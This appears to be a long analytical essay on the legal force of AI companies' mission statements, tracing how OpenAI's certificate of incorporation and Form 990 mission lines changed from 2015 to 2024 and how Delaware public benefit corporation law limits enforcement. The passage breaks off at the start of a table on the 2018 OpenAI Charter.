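# Mission statements of AI companies: what "safe" and "benefits humanity" commit them to, and how the wording has changed

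## Where mission wording is written and who can enforce it

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems say, in similar words, that their purpose is to make AI benefit all of humanity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside counsel Morley, Berger and Simmerman, quotes the clause stating that the company, which makes Claude, exists to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, also have mission statements. The companies put these statements on websites, in policy papers, in tax returns and in the filings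 that create a corporation. Press accounts often call all of these "the mission", though the law treats them very differently.

A company can quickly rewrite a mission statement on its website, and nobody can sue merely because humanity failed to benefit. A policy document, such as the OpenAI Charter of April 2018, usually adds principles and promises to the mission, but the company alone wrote it and can withdraw it. On Form 990, the annual return that a US tax-exempt organisation files with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the mission wording becomes a statement to the government about what the organisation's mission is. The wording has more legal force in a nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the corporation and states its legal purpose, because there it governs what the directors may do with the corporation's assets. In the certificate of a public benefit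 corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a named public benefit, the wording is one of several things that directors must weigh. In a contract with a regulator, it can become an obligation that the regulator can enforce in court.

| Document | Who can change the wording | Who can enforce it | What a breach would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | The company, at any time | No one, unless the words mislead customers or investors | Embarrassment; rarely, a regulator's case for deception |
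| Policy document | The company's board or management | No one, unless a contract or certificate adopts the policy | Embarrassment, and perhaps staff who resign |
| Tax return (Form 990) | The nonprofit, every year or by an amended return | The IRS, which can penalise an incorrect return | Up to $65,000 a return for a large organisation; criminal penalties for fraud |
| Nonprofit certificate | The nonprofit's board, and its members if it has any, through a state filing | The attorney general; seldom an outsider | Court orders over assets and directors; possible loss of tax exemption |
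| PBC certificate | The board proposes, and a majority of the voting stock approves | Stockholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million of stock if the company is listed | Usually nothing, if directors were informed and disinterested |
| Contract with a regulator | Both parties together | The regulator, in the agreed court | A court order to perform, and whatever other powers the regulator kept |

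Mission wording, a company's general statement of its purpose wherever it appears, differs from an operational pledge, which is a specific promise whose breach an outsider could recognise. Examples of operational pledges are "We will not build weapons" and a promise to pause training under stated conditions. Companies tend to put their mission wording in documents with legal force and their operational pledges in documents without it, so the legally binding statements are too vague to check.

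The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) is unusual in being both precise and enforceable. It requires OpenAI's PBC to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and the nonprofit above it to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before agreeing to change the PBC's mission. Compliance with both requirements is easy to check. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the memorandum ends only if both parties consent in writing. However, it sets no fine for a breach, and the notice requirement does not give the attorney general a veto. It gives him three weeks, and experts at OpenAI's expense, to decide whether to use powers he already has.

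### What a charitable purpose does to the money

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. Its certificate of incorporation states a charitable purpose, and the law requires it to use its assets for that purpose. It may pay staff, buy computers and own a profitable business, but it cannot distribute the surplus to its directors or backers, and if it sells the business it must receive fair value.

Regulators applied this rule when Health Net, a nonprofit health maintenance organisation in California, became a for-profit insurer in 1992. They required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a separate nonprofit health foundation, as the Tufts management scholar Ebrahim recounts in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. Most of the insurer's value therefore continued to serve a charitable purpose.

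Stockholders can sue the directors of an ordinary company for wasting its money. A charity has no stockholders, and its beneficiaries may be impossible to list, so the state's attorney general represents them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", which means that an official elected by Delaware's voters represents people worldwide. California's attorney general also has a claim to oversee OpenAI, because California law gives him primary responsibility for supervising charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California.

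If every beneficiary could sue, a charity would face endless lawsuits from people who disagree about what its purpose requires, especially when that purpose is as broad as benefiting humanity. The law therefore usually gives the right to sue to one public officer, the state attorney general. Exceptions vary by state, but a director of the charity can sometimes sue, and so can a donor who attached conditions to a gift. A user of the charity's products, or a citizen who thinks it has strayed from its purpose, can ordinarily only ask the attorney general to act.

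That arrangement makes enforcement depend on one office's staff, willingness to act and other concerns. Delaware's attorney general spent a year on OpenAI's restructuring and hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, as an independent financial adviser, which is much more scrutiny than most charities receive. The California negotiation also covered matters that have little to do with the charitable purpose of benefiting all of humanity. The memorandum's recitals mention OpenAI's jobs, offices and tax payments in the state, and OpenAI's first promise in it is to keep its headquarters in California.

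### Is the mission line on Form 990 binding?

Changes in a nonprofit's mission wording are easiest to track through Form 990, which the organisation must file every year and the public can read. Simon Willison, a software developer, collected OpenAI's mission lines from its returns for 2016 to 2024. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (2026), he argues, partly correctly, that the line has "actual legal weight" because the IRS can use it to judge whether an organisation is sticking to its mission and still deserves its tax exemption.

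Form 990 has two lines where an organisation can state its mission, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990* (2025). On line 1 of Part I, the summary page, the organisation describes either its mission or its most significant activities for the year, whichever it prefers to highlight. On line 1 of Part III, it gives the mission that its governing body has adopted. An organisation whose governing body has not adopted one can lawfully write "None", so the line itself seems unlikely to bind an organisation to a mission.

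An officer signs the organisation's return, including its mission statement, under penalty of perjury, according to Nonprofit Issues, a publication on nonprofit law. An organisation with more than about $1.3 million in gross receipts can owe $130 a day, up to $65,000, for a return that is late, incomplete or incorrect, and wilful fraud can bring fines and prison. But these penalties apply to misreporting, so if a board adopts a weaker mission and an officer reports it accurately, the return is correct.

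The IRS explains in its answers to common questions about the form that the mission line may describe an organisation's vision, goals and specific exempt purposes, but should not repeat the boilerplate charitable language of its organising document. On Form 1024, which organisations other than charities use to apply for exemption, the IRS asks for details of past, present and planned activities and will not recognise an exemption on a mission statement alone.

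Willison's claim is therefore somewhat too strong. The mission line is evidence that an IRS examiner could compare with what the organisation does, or that a lawyer in a later dispute could quote to show what the board thought its mission was in a given year. The obligation itself comes from the certificate and from tax law. When OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its tax return for 2024, Ebrahim read the edit as a sign that the board had abandoned its mission of safety. The edit may well be meaningful, but a tax return cannot amend the certificate, so it did not change what the certificate requires of OpenAI's nonprofit.

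### Delaware's public benefit corporation, section by section

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), and so is OpenAI Group, which has run OpenAI's business since October 2025. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporation law, governs PBCs.

Section 362 defines the form. The certificate must identify one or more "specific public benefits" and state in its heading that the company is a PBC. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on one or more categories of persons, entities, communities or interests other than stockholders as such. Humanity is a category of persons, if a large one, and the subchapter has no test of how specific a specific benefit has to be. The company's managers must then balance three things:

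- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit in the certificate.

The section assigns no weights to these and does not rank them. (OpenAI Group's certificate departs from this default, since its directors may consider only the mission on safety and security questions.)

Section 365 makes directors responsible for the balancing but removes most of the risk to them. They owe no duty to people because of those people's interest in the public benefit, or because the company's conduct affects their interests. Under what lawyers call the safe harbour, a director satisfies the duty to stockholders and the corporation if the decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director interested.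 Unless the certificate provides otherwise, the rules on directors' personal liability do not treat a failure to balance as bad faith or a breach of loyalty if there was no conflict of interest. Those rules allow a certificate to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but never for bad faith or disloyalty, so this classification determines whether a director may have to pay personally.

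Under section 366 the company must send its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement covers the board's objectives for promoting the benefit, its standards for measuring progress, the facts relevant to those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board thus judges the company by standards it chose itself. Delaware's statute requires the company to show the result only to stockholders, and leaves public reports and outside certification to the company's choice. Ebrahim writes that a PBC must report annually to its shareholders and the public, but that is true of OpenAI only because of its memorandum with California. Many states require more than Delaware. The law firm Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) lists mandatory third-party evaluations, dedicated benefit directors and public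 annual reports among the requirements elsewhere that Delaware did not adopt.

Section 367 limits who may sue over the balancing duty. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they file or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million of stock if that is less. Ebrahim put OpenAI's value at over $500 billion in early 2026, so 2% would be more than $10 billion. If OpenAI were listed, an investor could sue with $2 million of stock, about one five-thousandth of that amount. Listing would therefore allow many more shareholders to complain in court that the board had neglected the mission, though it is usually seen as a threat to a company's mission because it brings in more investors who want profit.

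Until July 2020, a PBC needed approval from two-thirds of its voting stock to delete or amend its public benefit, or to merge into a company without one. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* repealed that rule. The synopsis on the *HB 341* (2020) page of Plural Policy, a legislation tracker, describes the new threshold for leaving the form as a majority. The ordinary procedure for amending a certificate now applies. The board must start the process, since stockholders cannot amend a certificate against the board's will, as the online law textbook Open Casebook explains. Then, under section 242 of the Delaware Code, a majority of the outstanding stock with a right to vote must approve the amendment.

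A founder who controls the board and just over half the votes can remove the public benefit from the certificate without any official's approval. A company that wants stronger protection has to add it, for instance by writing a higher voting threshold into the certificate or giving an outside body a say. OpenAI's nonprofit must approve any change to OpenAI Group's mission for as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of stock.

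### An invented case: a risky product and a board that needs revenue

Suppose a company called Larkspur AI, PBC has a certificate of incorporation that states its purpose as developing AI "for the benefit of humanity". The company is worth $20 billion and its shares are not listed. It has built a voice companion for teenagers. Its safety team finds that in about one in 400 long conversations, the product encourages a distressed user to stop taking prescribed medication, and the team recommends a four-month delay. Management expects $900 million in first-year sales, and the company has enough cash for seven months. The five directors read the safety report and question the team for two hours. They vote four to one to release the product with a warning, and some teenagers are later harmed.

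A pension fund with 1% of the shares, worth $200 million, cannot sue alone over a claim that the board neglected humanity's benefit. If it finds an ally and the two together hold 2.3%, they must still plead facts that take the board's decision outside the safe harbour, and there are only a few ways to do that.

The fund could argue that the board was uninformed, but the directors read the report and questioned the people who wrote it. It could argue that the directors had a conflict of interest because all five own Larkspur stock and stand to gain from the sales. Under section 365 that is not enough, though a director's secret stake in the firm that distributes the product would be. Or it could argue that nobody of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved the release. The directors will answer that the product comforts many lonely teenagers, that it carries a warning, and that a bankrupt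 Larkspur could not pay for any safety research. The judge does not have to agree with that answer, only to find that a sensible person might accept it. The fund would probably lose before trial.

The only Delaware ruling of this kind had a similar outcome. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, ran short of cash in early 2025 and accepted a financing deal that gave two of its largest lenders control. Stockholders sued, and Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, on 29 July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the plaintiffs accepted that the committee that reviewed the deal was independent and disinterested, and they did not plead facts that would overcome the safe harbour. The court suggested that it might examine a PBC's sale of control more closely than an everyday decision, but the law firm Reed Smith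 notes that it dismissed the case without specifying what that scrutiny would involve. The ruling concerns a change of control at a lender, and no Delaware court has yet used the balancing duty to judge a decision about the safety of an AI product, so Larkspur's odds are an inference from the text and one related case.

The fund would have a stronger case if the chief executive had kept the safety report from the board and the directors had voted without asking for one. Their decision would then not be informed, and the safe harbour would not cover it. The fund would still have to show that the directors failed to balance the three interests. Even then, it might collect nothing from them personally if Larkspur's certificate excuses directors from damages for carelessness. It would have a better chance of getting a court order, such as one that stops further sales until the board has considered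 the report properly.

The family of an injured teenager has no claim under this statute, whatever the board did. Under section 365, the directors owe the family no duty on account of the public benefit or the harm, and under section 367, only holders of the required stock can sue to enforce the benefit. The subchapter gives the attorney general no role in enforcing it either, a large practical difference between a PBC and a charity. The family can still sue over negligence or a defective product. Plaintiffs have brought wrongful death and negligence claims against OpenAI, as Ebrahim notes. Such claims depend on what a product did to somebody, so they would be available even against a company with no mission statement.

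### Vague purposes, and what they permit

Larkspur's directors had an easy defence partly because of the safe harbour and partly because the purpose was vague. "Benefit humanity" sets no quantity or deadline, and it gives no rule for judging a product that helps a million people and hurts fifty. It also does not settle whether a company should release a risky system now or let a less careful rival release one first. Morley and his co-authors report that Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. The founders may be right, but a board that believes this can defend almost any profitable decision as serving the mission, and a court would have trouble proving otherwise.

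Ebrahim argues that because neither the mission of OpenAI's nonprofit nor that of its PBC explicitly mentions safety, it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it. Including the word "safely" would give an attorney general or a stockholder some text to cite, but it would be a weak tool. The word sets no threshold, and a PBC's directors would have the same safe harbour with or without it in the certificate. A concrete limit would be stronger. Delaware law allows a certificate to expressly limit what the corporation may do, and a sentence such as "the company shall not release a model that has failed its own published safety tests" would give a court a yes-or-no question to answer. It would also tie the company to tests that may look foolish in three years, which is one reason lawyers seldom write such sentences.

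Broad corporate purposes are normal, as corporate lawyers reply to complaints about vagueness. Section 102 of the Delaware Code's *Title 8* lets an ordinary company state that its purpose is to engage in "any lawful act or activity", without mentioning anyone's benefit. A clause about humanity is narrower, and it allows a board to give up profit, though it rarely compels the board to do so. In *Drakes Landing*, the court held that PBC directors who sell control of the company need not seek the highest price for stockholders. Delaware places the duty to seek that price, called *Revlon* after the case that established it, on ordinary boards. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) writes that PBC directors "can and must" balance the other interests. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, a commentary in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate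 Governance, concludes that a disinterested, informed board with a rational purpose should have significant protection and flexibility.

How much this permission adds is debatable. Directors of an ordinary company can already delay a product or spend heavily on testing if they can connect the decision to the company's long-run value, and courts seldom second-guess them. The PBC form matters most when they can't make that connection, either because a bidder who cares less about the mission offers more for the company or because the decision gives up money the company will never get back. A Larkspur board that had voted to wait four months and risk insolvency would have been as safe from its stockholders as the board that voted to sell. Since the law protects both votes, a great deal depends on who chooses the directors. The nonprofit's board chooses them at OpenAI Group, and a trust is meant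 to choose a majority of them at Anthropic.

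## OpenAI's certificate and tax returns, 2015 to the latest filing

Since 2015, the nonprofit whose board chooses OpenAI Group's directors has stated its purpose in both its certificate of incorporation and its Form 990 tax returns, and the two wordings have seldom matched. OpenAI rewrote the certificate's purpose clause in April 2020, and it changed the mission line on its tax return five times between the returns for 2016 and 2024. The latest change replaced that line with a sentence that had already been in the certificate for more than five years. The change removed the word "safely", and critics took it as a change in what OpenAI is for.

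OpenAI's tax returns are easy to find, but its certificate is not. The *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (Form 990) for 2024 states that the organisation makes none of its governing documents available to the public "except as required by law". The certificate's history therefore has to come from papers that OpenAI gave to regulators, and from briefs and petitions that quote the certificate.

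### Two versions of the purpose clause

OpenAI filed its original certificate on 8 December 2015 and attached a copy to its California charity registration, the *Initial Registration Form* (2017). In that copy, the corporation's specific purpose is "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The clause adds that the public will benefit from the results and that the corporation "will seek to open source technology" when applicable, that is, publish it for anyone to use and adapt. It also rules out running the corporation for anyone's private gain. The clause does not mention AGI, humanity or safety.

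OpenAI replaced the clause in an amended certificate dated 23 April 2020, according to *An Open Letter* (2025) from Not for Private Gain, a group of legal scholars, AI researchers, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees who opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), from a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, reproduces most of the new clause from a brief that Delaware's attorney general filed in December 2024. The specific purpose was now "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research. OpenAI had already used those words in its Charter of April 2018, and the amendment gave them legal force.

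The new clause in the 2020 text also mentions safety, which the 2015 text did not. Under the next sentence, the corporation "may also" carry out research or support other work "to safely develop and distribute such technology", including safety policy research. Because the clause uses "may" rather than "shall", it permits the nonprofit to spend money on safety but does not expressly require it to.

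The amendment also removed the open-source aim. OpenAI now promised only that it "will seek to distribute" the technology for the public benefit when applicable. The coalition's *Petition for Attorney General Action* calls this an illegal diversion of charitable assets. It cites *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County*, a 1953 California decision, for the rule that a charity may not use assets it received under an old purpose to pursue a new one. On that view, gifts from before the amendment, and any technology that OpenAI built with them, are still subject to the open-source aim. OpenAI received almost $50 million in donations and grants in 2018 alone.

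Even if the rule is sound, the original promise is a weak basis for the coalition's case. OpenAI undertook only to "seek" to open-source its technology "when applicable", so a board that thought a model too dangerous to publish could have kept it private under the 2015 wording too. The coalition itself concedes that there is reason for concern about open-source AI. To show that the amendment diverted anything, the coalition would have to identify technology that the old clause required OpenAI to publish and the new clause let it keep private.

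Only OpenAI's directors vote on such an amendment. Under the bylaws that OpenAI filed in California, the directors are the corporation's only members, and the members vote on any change to the certificate. The original certificate, however, provides that the corporation has no members. OpenAI's return for 2024, when it had nine directors, reports the same arrangement as the bylaws. Those nine people would vote on an amendment twice, once as directors and once as members, so the second vote is not the safeguard it would be in a charity with a separate membership, such as several thousand subscribers.

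OpenAI now describes its history as if the 2020 wording had been there from the start. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders "adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity" and then chose a nonprofit as the best vehicle for it. Not for Private Gain quotes an April 2025 court filing that likewise gives OpenAI "one mission" since December 2015. The founders did announce a similar goal that month, to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. But the purpose they wrote into the certificate was narrower and more modest, to fund AI research and try to publish the results.

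### The mission line, return by return

Willison put the mission lines he had collected into a version-control repository, a programmers' tool that shows exactly which words changed between drafts. The table shows his comparison beside the purpose clause in force at the end of each tax year.

| Tax year | What OpenAI changed in the mission line | Safety wording in the line | Purpose clause in the certificate |
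|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | First version: advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole", help the world build safe AI, share plans openly | "safe AI technology" | 2015 text: fund AI research, seek to open-source it |
| 2018 and 2019 | Removed the passage on openly sharing plans and working "as part of a larger community" | "safe AI technology" | 2015 text |
| 2020 | Removed "as a whole" after "humanity" | "safe AI technology" | 2020 text: ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |
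| 2021 | Made it the mission to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence"; replaced helping the world build safe AI with developing and deploying it itself | "safe AI technology" | 2020 text |
| 2022 and 2023 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" | "safely" and "safe AI technology" | 2020 text |
| 2024 | Replaced everything with one sentence: ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None | 2020 text |

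The tax year is a poor guide to when OpenAI made an edit, because an organisation writes its return after the year ends. OpenAI filed its 2018 return on 15 November 2019, according to the *Petition for Attorney General Action*. The passage about openly sharing plans therefore disappeared eight months after OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, and about five months before the certificate lost its open-source aim. The return changed before the certificate on openness, but years after it on "all of humanity". Nobody at OpenAI seems to have thought the two documents had to agree.

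The edit for 2021 received little attention, but it changed the substance more than most. Until then, OpenAI had told the IRS that it wanted to help the world build safe AI. In its returns for 2021 to 2023, its stated mission was to build the technology itself, which did not match the purpose in its certificate. Not for Private Gain points out that building AGI is only one way for OpenAI to pursue that purpose. It quotes Greg Brockman, a co-founder, who said in 2019 that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" and that the aim was for AGI to go well for the world. The difference would matter if OpenAI ever had to consider stopping, because stopping might serve a mission to make AGI go well but would mean failing at a mission to build it.

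The word "safely" first appeared in the tax return for 2022, which OpenAI cannot have completed before 2023. In May 2023, Altman told Congress that each director had to further a mission of "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial", according to the same letter. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract governing one of its for-profit companies, had described the nonprofit's mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". OpenAI seems to have regularly mentioned safety when describing its mission in this period, including in the tax return, but it never amended the certificate to match.

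### What the return for 2024 contains

Altman signed the return for 2024 on 17 November 2025. Twenty days earlier, the nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. had become the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI had announced that its business was now a PBC. Because the return covers 2024, it describes the old structure under the new name. OpenAI entered the short mission sentence twice, on the summary page and on the line for the board-adopted mission.

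Safety is missing from both lines but appears elsewhere in the return. A little below the mission line, in the account of the year's work, OpenAI explains that it formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 because of the importance of building general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity", the exact phrase that was deleted. The account ends with a reference to "safe, effective, and productive" AI. Perhaps OpenAI's staff reused text from an earlier return and nobody noticed the mismatch. Either way, the return as a whole is poor evidence that OpenAI had decided to stop describing its work as safe.

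The short mission line was probably deliberate. OpenAI reports that its audit committee, all independent directors, reviewed and approved the return, and that every director received a copy before it went to the IRS. The directors could have objected, though they may not have read it closely.

The nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024, and about $6.3 million of that, or 82%, paid for safety research. Fourteen grants went to universities and research groups for work on "superalignment", OpenAI's name for the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Another $1 million went to the AI Safety Fund and $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety. The nonprofit had one employee that year and ended it with $14.7 million in assets. These figures exclude OpenAI's business, which had a vastly larger budget, so the grants reveal little about it. The business disbanded its own superalignment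 team in May 2024, as the *Petition for Attorney General Action* notes.

In the return, OpenAI also states that each of its related organisations is "legally bound" to pursue the nonprofit's mission. This legal claim would matter more than the mission line if it held for every company in the group. In a note on how it protects its tax exemption, OpenAI adds that it requires the governing documents of its for-profit subsidiaries to put the exempt purpose ahead of maximising profit for other participants.

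The claim has good support for at least one of these companies, Aestas, LLC, which is among the dozen taxable companies that the return lists as related to the nonprofit. A notice at the head of OpenAI's agreement for Aestas, dated 10 April 2023, provides that the company's duties to the mission and to the principles in the OpenAI Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". It also warns investors that the company may never make a profit. So OpenAI had a contract with investors that referred to safe AGI, while its own certificate permitted work on safety but did not require it. The contract probably helped OpenAI more than it helped the public. Managers could cite it to an investor who complained about forgone profits, but members of the public were not parties to it and would have had trouble enforcing it.

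By the time Altman signed the return, the main business was also "legally bound" to the mission in a weaker sense. Not for Private Gain's *November Update* confirms that OpenAI Group's certificate adopts the charitable mission as its public benefit. But under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the mission must take precedence over profit only on safety and security questions. In other decisions, the directors balance the two.

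### Did the deletion change anyone's legal duty?

The tax return Altman signed did not change an attorney general's powers to act against the nonprofit's directors over a dangerous product, because the directors' duty comes from the certificate. OpenAI reported only one significant change to its governing documents since its previous return, the new name. A new purpose clause would surely have counted as significant, so the clause of April 2020 seems to have survived the restructuring intact. Its main sentence now also appears on the return's mission line.

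The deletion could still have a small effect as evidence, because a court could consider a tax return when interpreting the certificate. Courts in Delaware and California interpret a certificate much as they interpret a contract, as Not for Private Gain explains in its notes on the case law. Delaware courts give the words their plain meaning and look at outside evidence only if the words are ambiguous. California courts admit such evidence more readily, as long as the words can reasonably have the meaning it is offered to prove.

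The dispute would then be about what "benefits all of humanity" requires. An attorney general would argue that AGI which causes a catastrophe does not benefit all of humanity, so the sentence requires safety without using the word. She could cite *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision, which held that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals". The directors' lawyers would probably point to the sentence that begins "may also" and argue that whoever drafted it thought about safety and chose to permit work on it instead of requiring it.

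The attorney general's reading seems clearly better in an extreme case, such as the release of a model that the directors knew could help someone cause mass deaths. It is hard to see what a duty to benefit all of humanity would exclude if it allowed that. The argument is more difficult for a product that helps many people and harms some, and there a reference to safety would help her a little. The earlier returns would also help her, because OpenAI referred to "safe AI technology" in eight consecutive returns. Its chief executive also told Congress that the mission was safe AGI. She could still cite those statements after OpenAI shortened the line in 2025, though the directors could cite that one return in reply.

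OpenAI's clearest safety obligations now come from concessions that the two attorneys general obtained in the October 2025 restructuring. Not for Private Gain's *Update* (2026) treats the business's duty to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions as the most important of these. This duty is more specific than the mission statement's earlier reference to safety, which the nonprofit dropped from the tax return it filed weeks later.

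### Ebrahim's criticism and OpenAI's explanation

Ebrahim noticed the missing word while reviewing the return and made it the centre of an article on OpenAI's restructuring. He reads the deletion as an explicit signal that OpenAI now prioritises profits over the safety of its products. He also uses it to argue that the two boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board when he wrote, so he doubts that they can oversee themselves. He blames the attorneys general as well as the board, and says it is unclear whether California's attorney general knew about the edit.

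His point about accountability is partly right, but the deletion did not create the problem. The certificate's main statement of purpose has lacked the word "safely" since 2015, including in the two years when the tax return had it. If the omission weakens the boards' accountability, it did so just as much in 2023, when OpenAI told the IRS that its AI would safely benefit humanity. Restoring the word to Form 990 would change only the version of the mission statement that mattered least.

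*OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that OpenAI should use the PBC's certificate to explain in more detail what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit all of humanity. That would put the detail in a public document that the company cannot change as easily as a web page.

Ebrahim's claim about priorities is harder to judge. The timing supports him, since OpenAI shortened the line just as it gave investors ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. Yet the new sentence came from OpenAI's seven-year-old Charter, which critics often cite against it. OpenAI also continued to discuss safety in the same return and, as Ebrahim acknowledges, on its website. The edit alone seems weak evidence of a change in priorities. Decisions about testing, staffing and release dates would be much better evidence for or against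 such a change.

*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), published in Fortune, reports how OpenAI explained the changes when it announced its restructuring. The company said "We rephrased our mission" to the sentence about all of humanity. It said it had planned to achieve the mission mainly "by attempting to build safe AGI" and by sharing the benefits widely. Its wording and approach had changed, according to the company, but its goal of benefiting humanity had not.

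The quotation seems to describe the earlier change from the founders' original wording to the present mission, rather than the November 2025 edit to the tax return. It is in the past tense and describes a plan that OpenAI had made at the time of the rephrasing. OpenAI was using the new sentence by April 2018 and had it in the certificate by April 2020. If the quotation does refer to that earlier change, it does not explain why OpenAI waited until late 2025 to use the sentence on Form 990, or why it dropped the references to safety when it did. Gioino's article contains no statement from OpenAI about the form itself.

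The explanation still matters because it treats safety as part of the plan, not the mission. On this account, benefiting humanity is the goal, and building safe AGI is the main way OpenAI chose to pursue it. That position is coherent and matches the 2020 clause, where the work on safety also comes after the main purpose. But it leaves safety less protected, because a board can replace a plan by an ordinary decision, while replacing a purpose requires amending the certificate. When OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of the business, it also said that "our mission remains the same", which was accurate about the sentence in the certificate but made no commitment about the plan.

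### The loss of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"

When OpenAI removed "safely", it also removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which drew less notice. Every return from 2016 to 2023 had described its work that way. The founders used the phrase in their December 2015 announcement, and OpenAI repeated it in 2017 in the primary activity section of its California registration form.

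Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, quoted the phrase to California's attorney general as OpenAI's "express purpose" and asked him to investigate whether the nonprofit had come under the effective control of its for-profit subsidiary. "Express purpose" slightly overstated the phrase's legal status. The phrase described OpenAI's activities on a form that the company's president had signed under penalty of perjury, so an investigator could fairly ask whether it was true, but it was never in the purpose clause. The certificate attached to the form provided only that OpenAI was not organised for "the private gain of any person", and Not for Private Gain shows that this wording survived in the 2020 version. A ban on private gain stops insiders from taking a charity's money, but the charity's business may still have to earn money.

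OpenAI had been raising money from investors since March 2019, with the first investors' returns capped at 100 times what they put in. It used the phrase in six more tax returns after that. The company could have defended this by pointing to its contracts, since the agreement for Aestas put the mission first and promised investors nothing. That defence had weakened by late 2024, because OpenAI then had a fairly pressing need to generate a financial return. A funding round that year raised $6.6 billion on the condition, as Ebrahim describes it, that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional for-profit business.

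The restructuring then changed the law that applied to the business. OpenAI Group's directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests in most of their decisions, whereas the old agreements had placed those interests below the mission. OpenAI could hardly have kept claiming that this business was unconstrained by a need for profit. Of the two deletions, the removal of that claim is the one that matches a real change in directors' duties, although the restructuring documents made the change and the tax return only reflected it. It is therefore better evidence of what happened to OpenAI in 2025 than the removal of the word about safety.

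### Corrections to press accounts

Press coverage in early 2026 spread several mistakes that can be corrected from the documents. Gioino reported that "safely" had appeared in every IRS filing before the 2024 return, but it appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023. The confusion is understandable, because all eight earlier returns contained the phrase "safe AI technology". The 2024 return is the first whose mission line contains no reference to safety, which is a larger change than dropping an adverb that had been there for two years.

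The headline's count of six changes is also wrong. Gioino lists six different wordings, which means five changes. Counting each altered phrase separately would give a much higher number, since OpenAI made several edits at once in 2021 and replaced nearly the whole text in 2024.

The same article makes a more serious error about tax when it says that the 2024 return was the last time OpenAI claimed tax-exempt status. This confuses the nonprofit with its business, which was already taxable. The return lists OpenAI's operating companies as taxable partnerships and corporations. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit continues as the OpenAI Foundation. In the return that Altman signed after the restructuring, OpenAI still describes the nonprofit as exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers charities.

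Gioino and Ebrahim also wrote that the Foundation gave up about three-quarters of its control. They based this on its 26% share of OpenAI Group's stock, but that share doesn't determine how much control it has. The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors, as Ebrahim notes elsewhere in his article, and a stockholder with 26% would not normally have that power. The Foundation instead gave up most of its claim on future profits above the old cap.

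Because the Foundation is still an exempt charity, it has to keep filing Form 990 and filling in the mission line. The 2025 return must account for the restructuring, including any change OpenAI made to the certificate after November 2025 and before filing.

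## The OpenAI Charter of 2018 and the principles of 2026

The mission sentence on OpenAI's latest tax return comes from the OpenAI Charter, a one-page policy document the company published in April 2018. The Charter also sets out four groups of principles and a promise that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a second set of principles without this promise on 26 April 2026, the day before Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company went to trial. OpenAI kept the Charter on its website, and its agreement with California's attorney general requires the company to publish it, although some writers concluded that the new principles had replaced it.

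### The Charter's twelve sentences

OpenAI opens the Charter with its mission and its definition of AGI. It says it will try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others do so. Twelve sentences follow, in four parts. The table separates aspirations from promises that an outsider could see OpenAI break.

| Part | What OpenAI wrote, in brief | Aspiration or checkable promise |
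|---|---|---|
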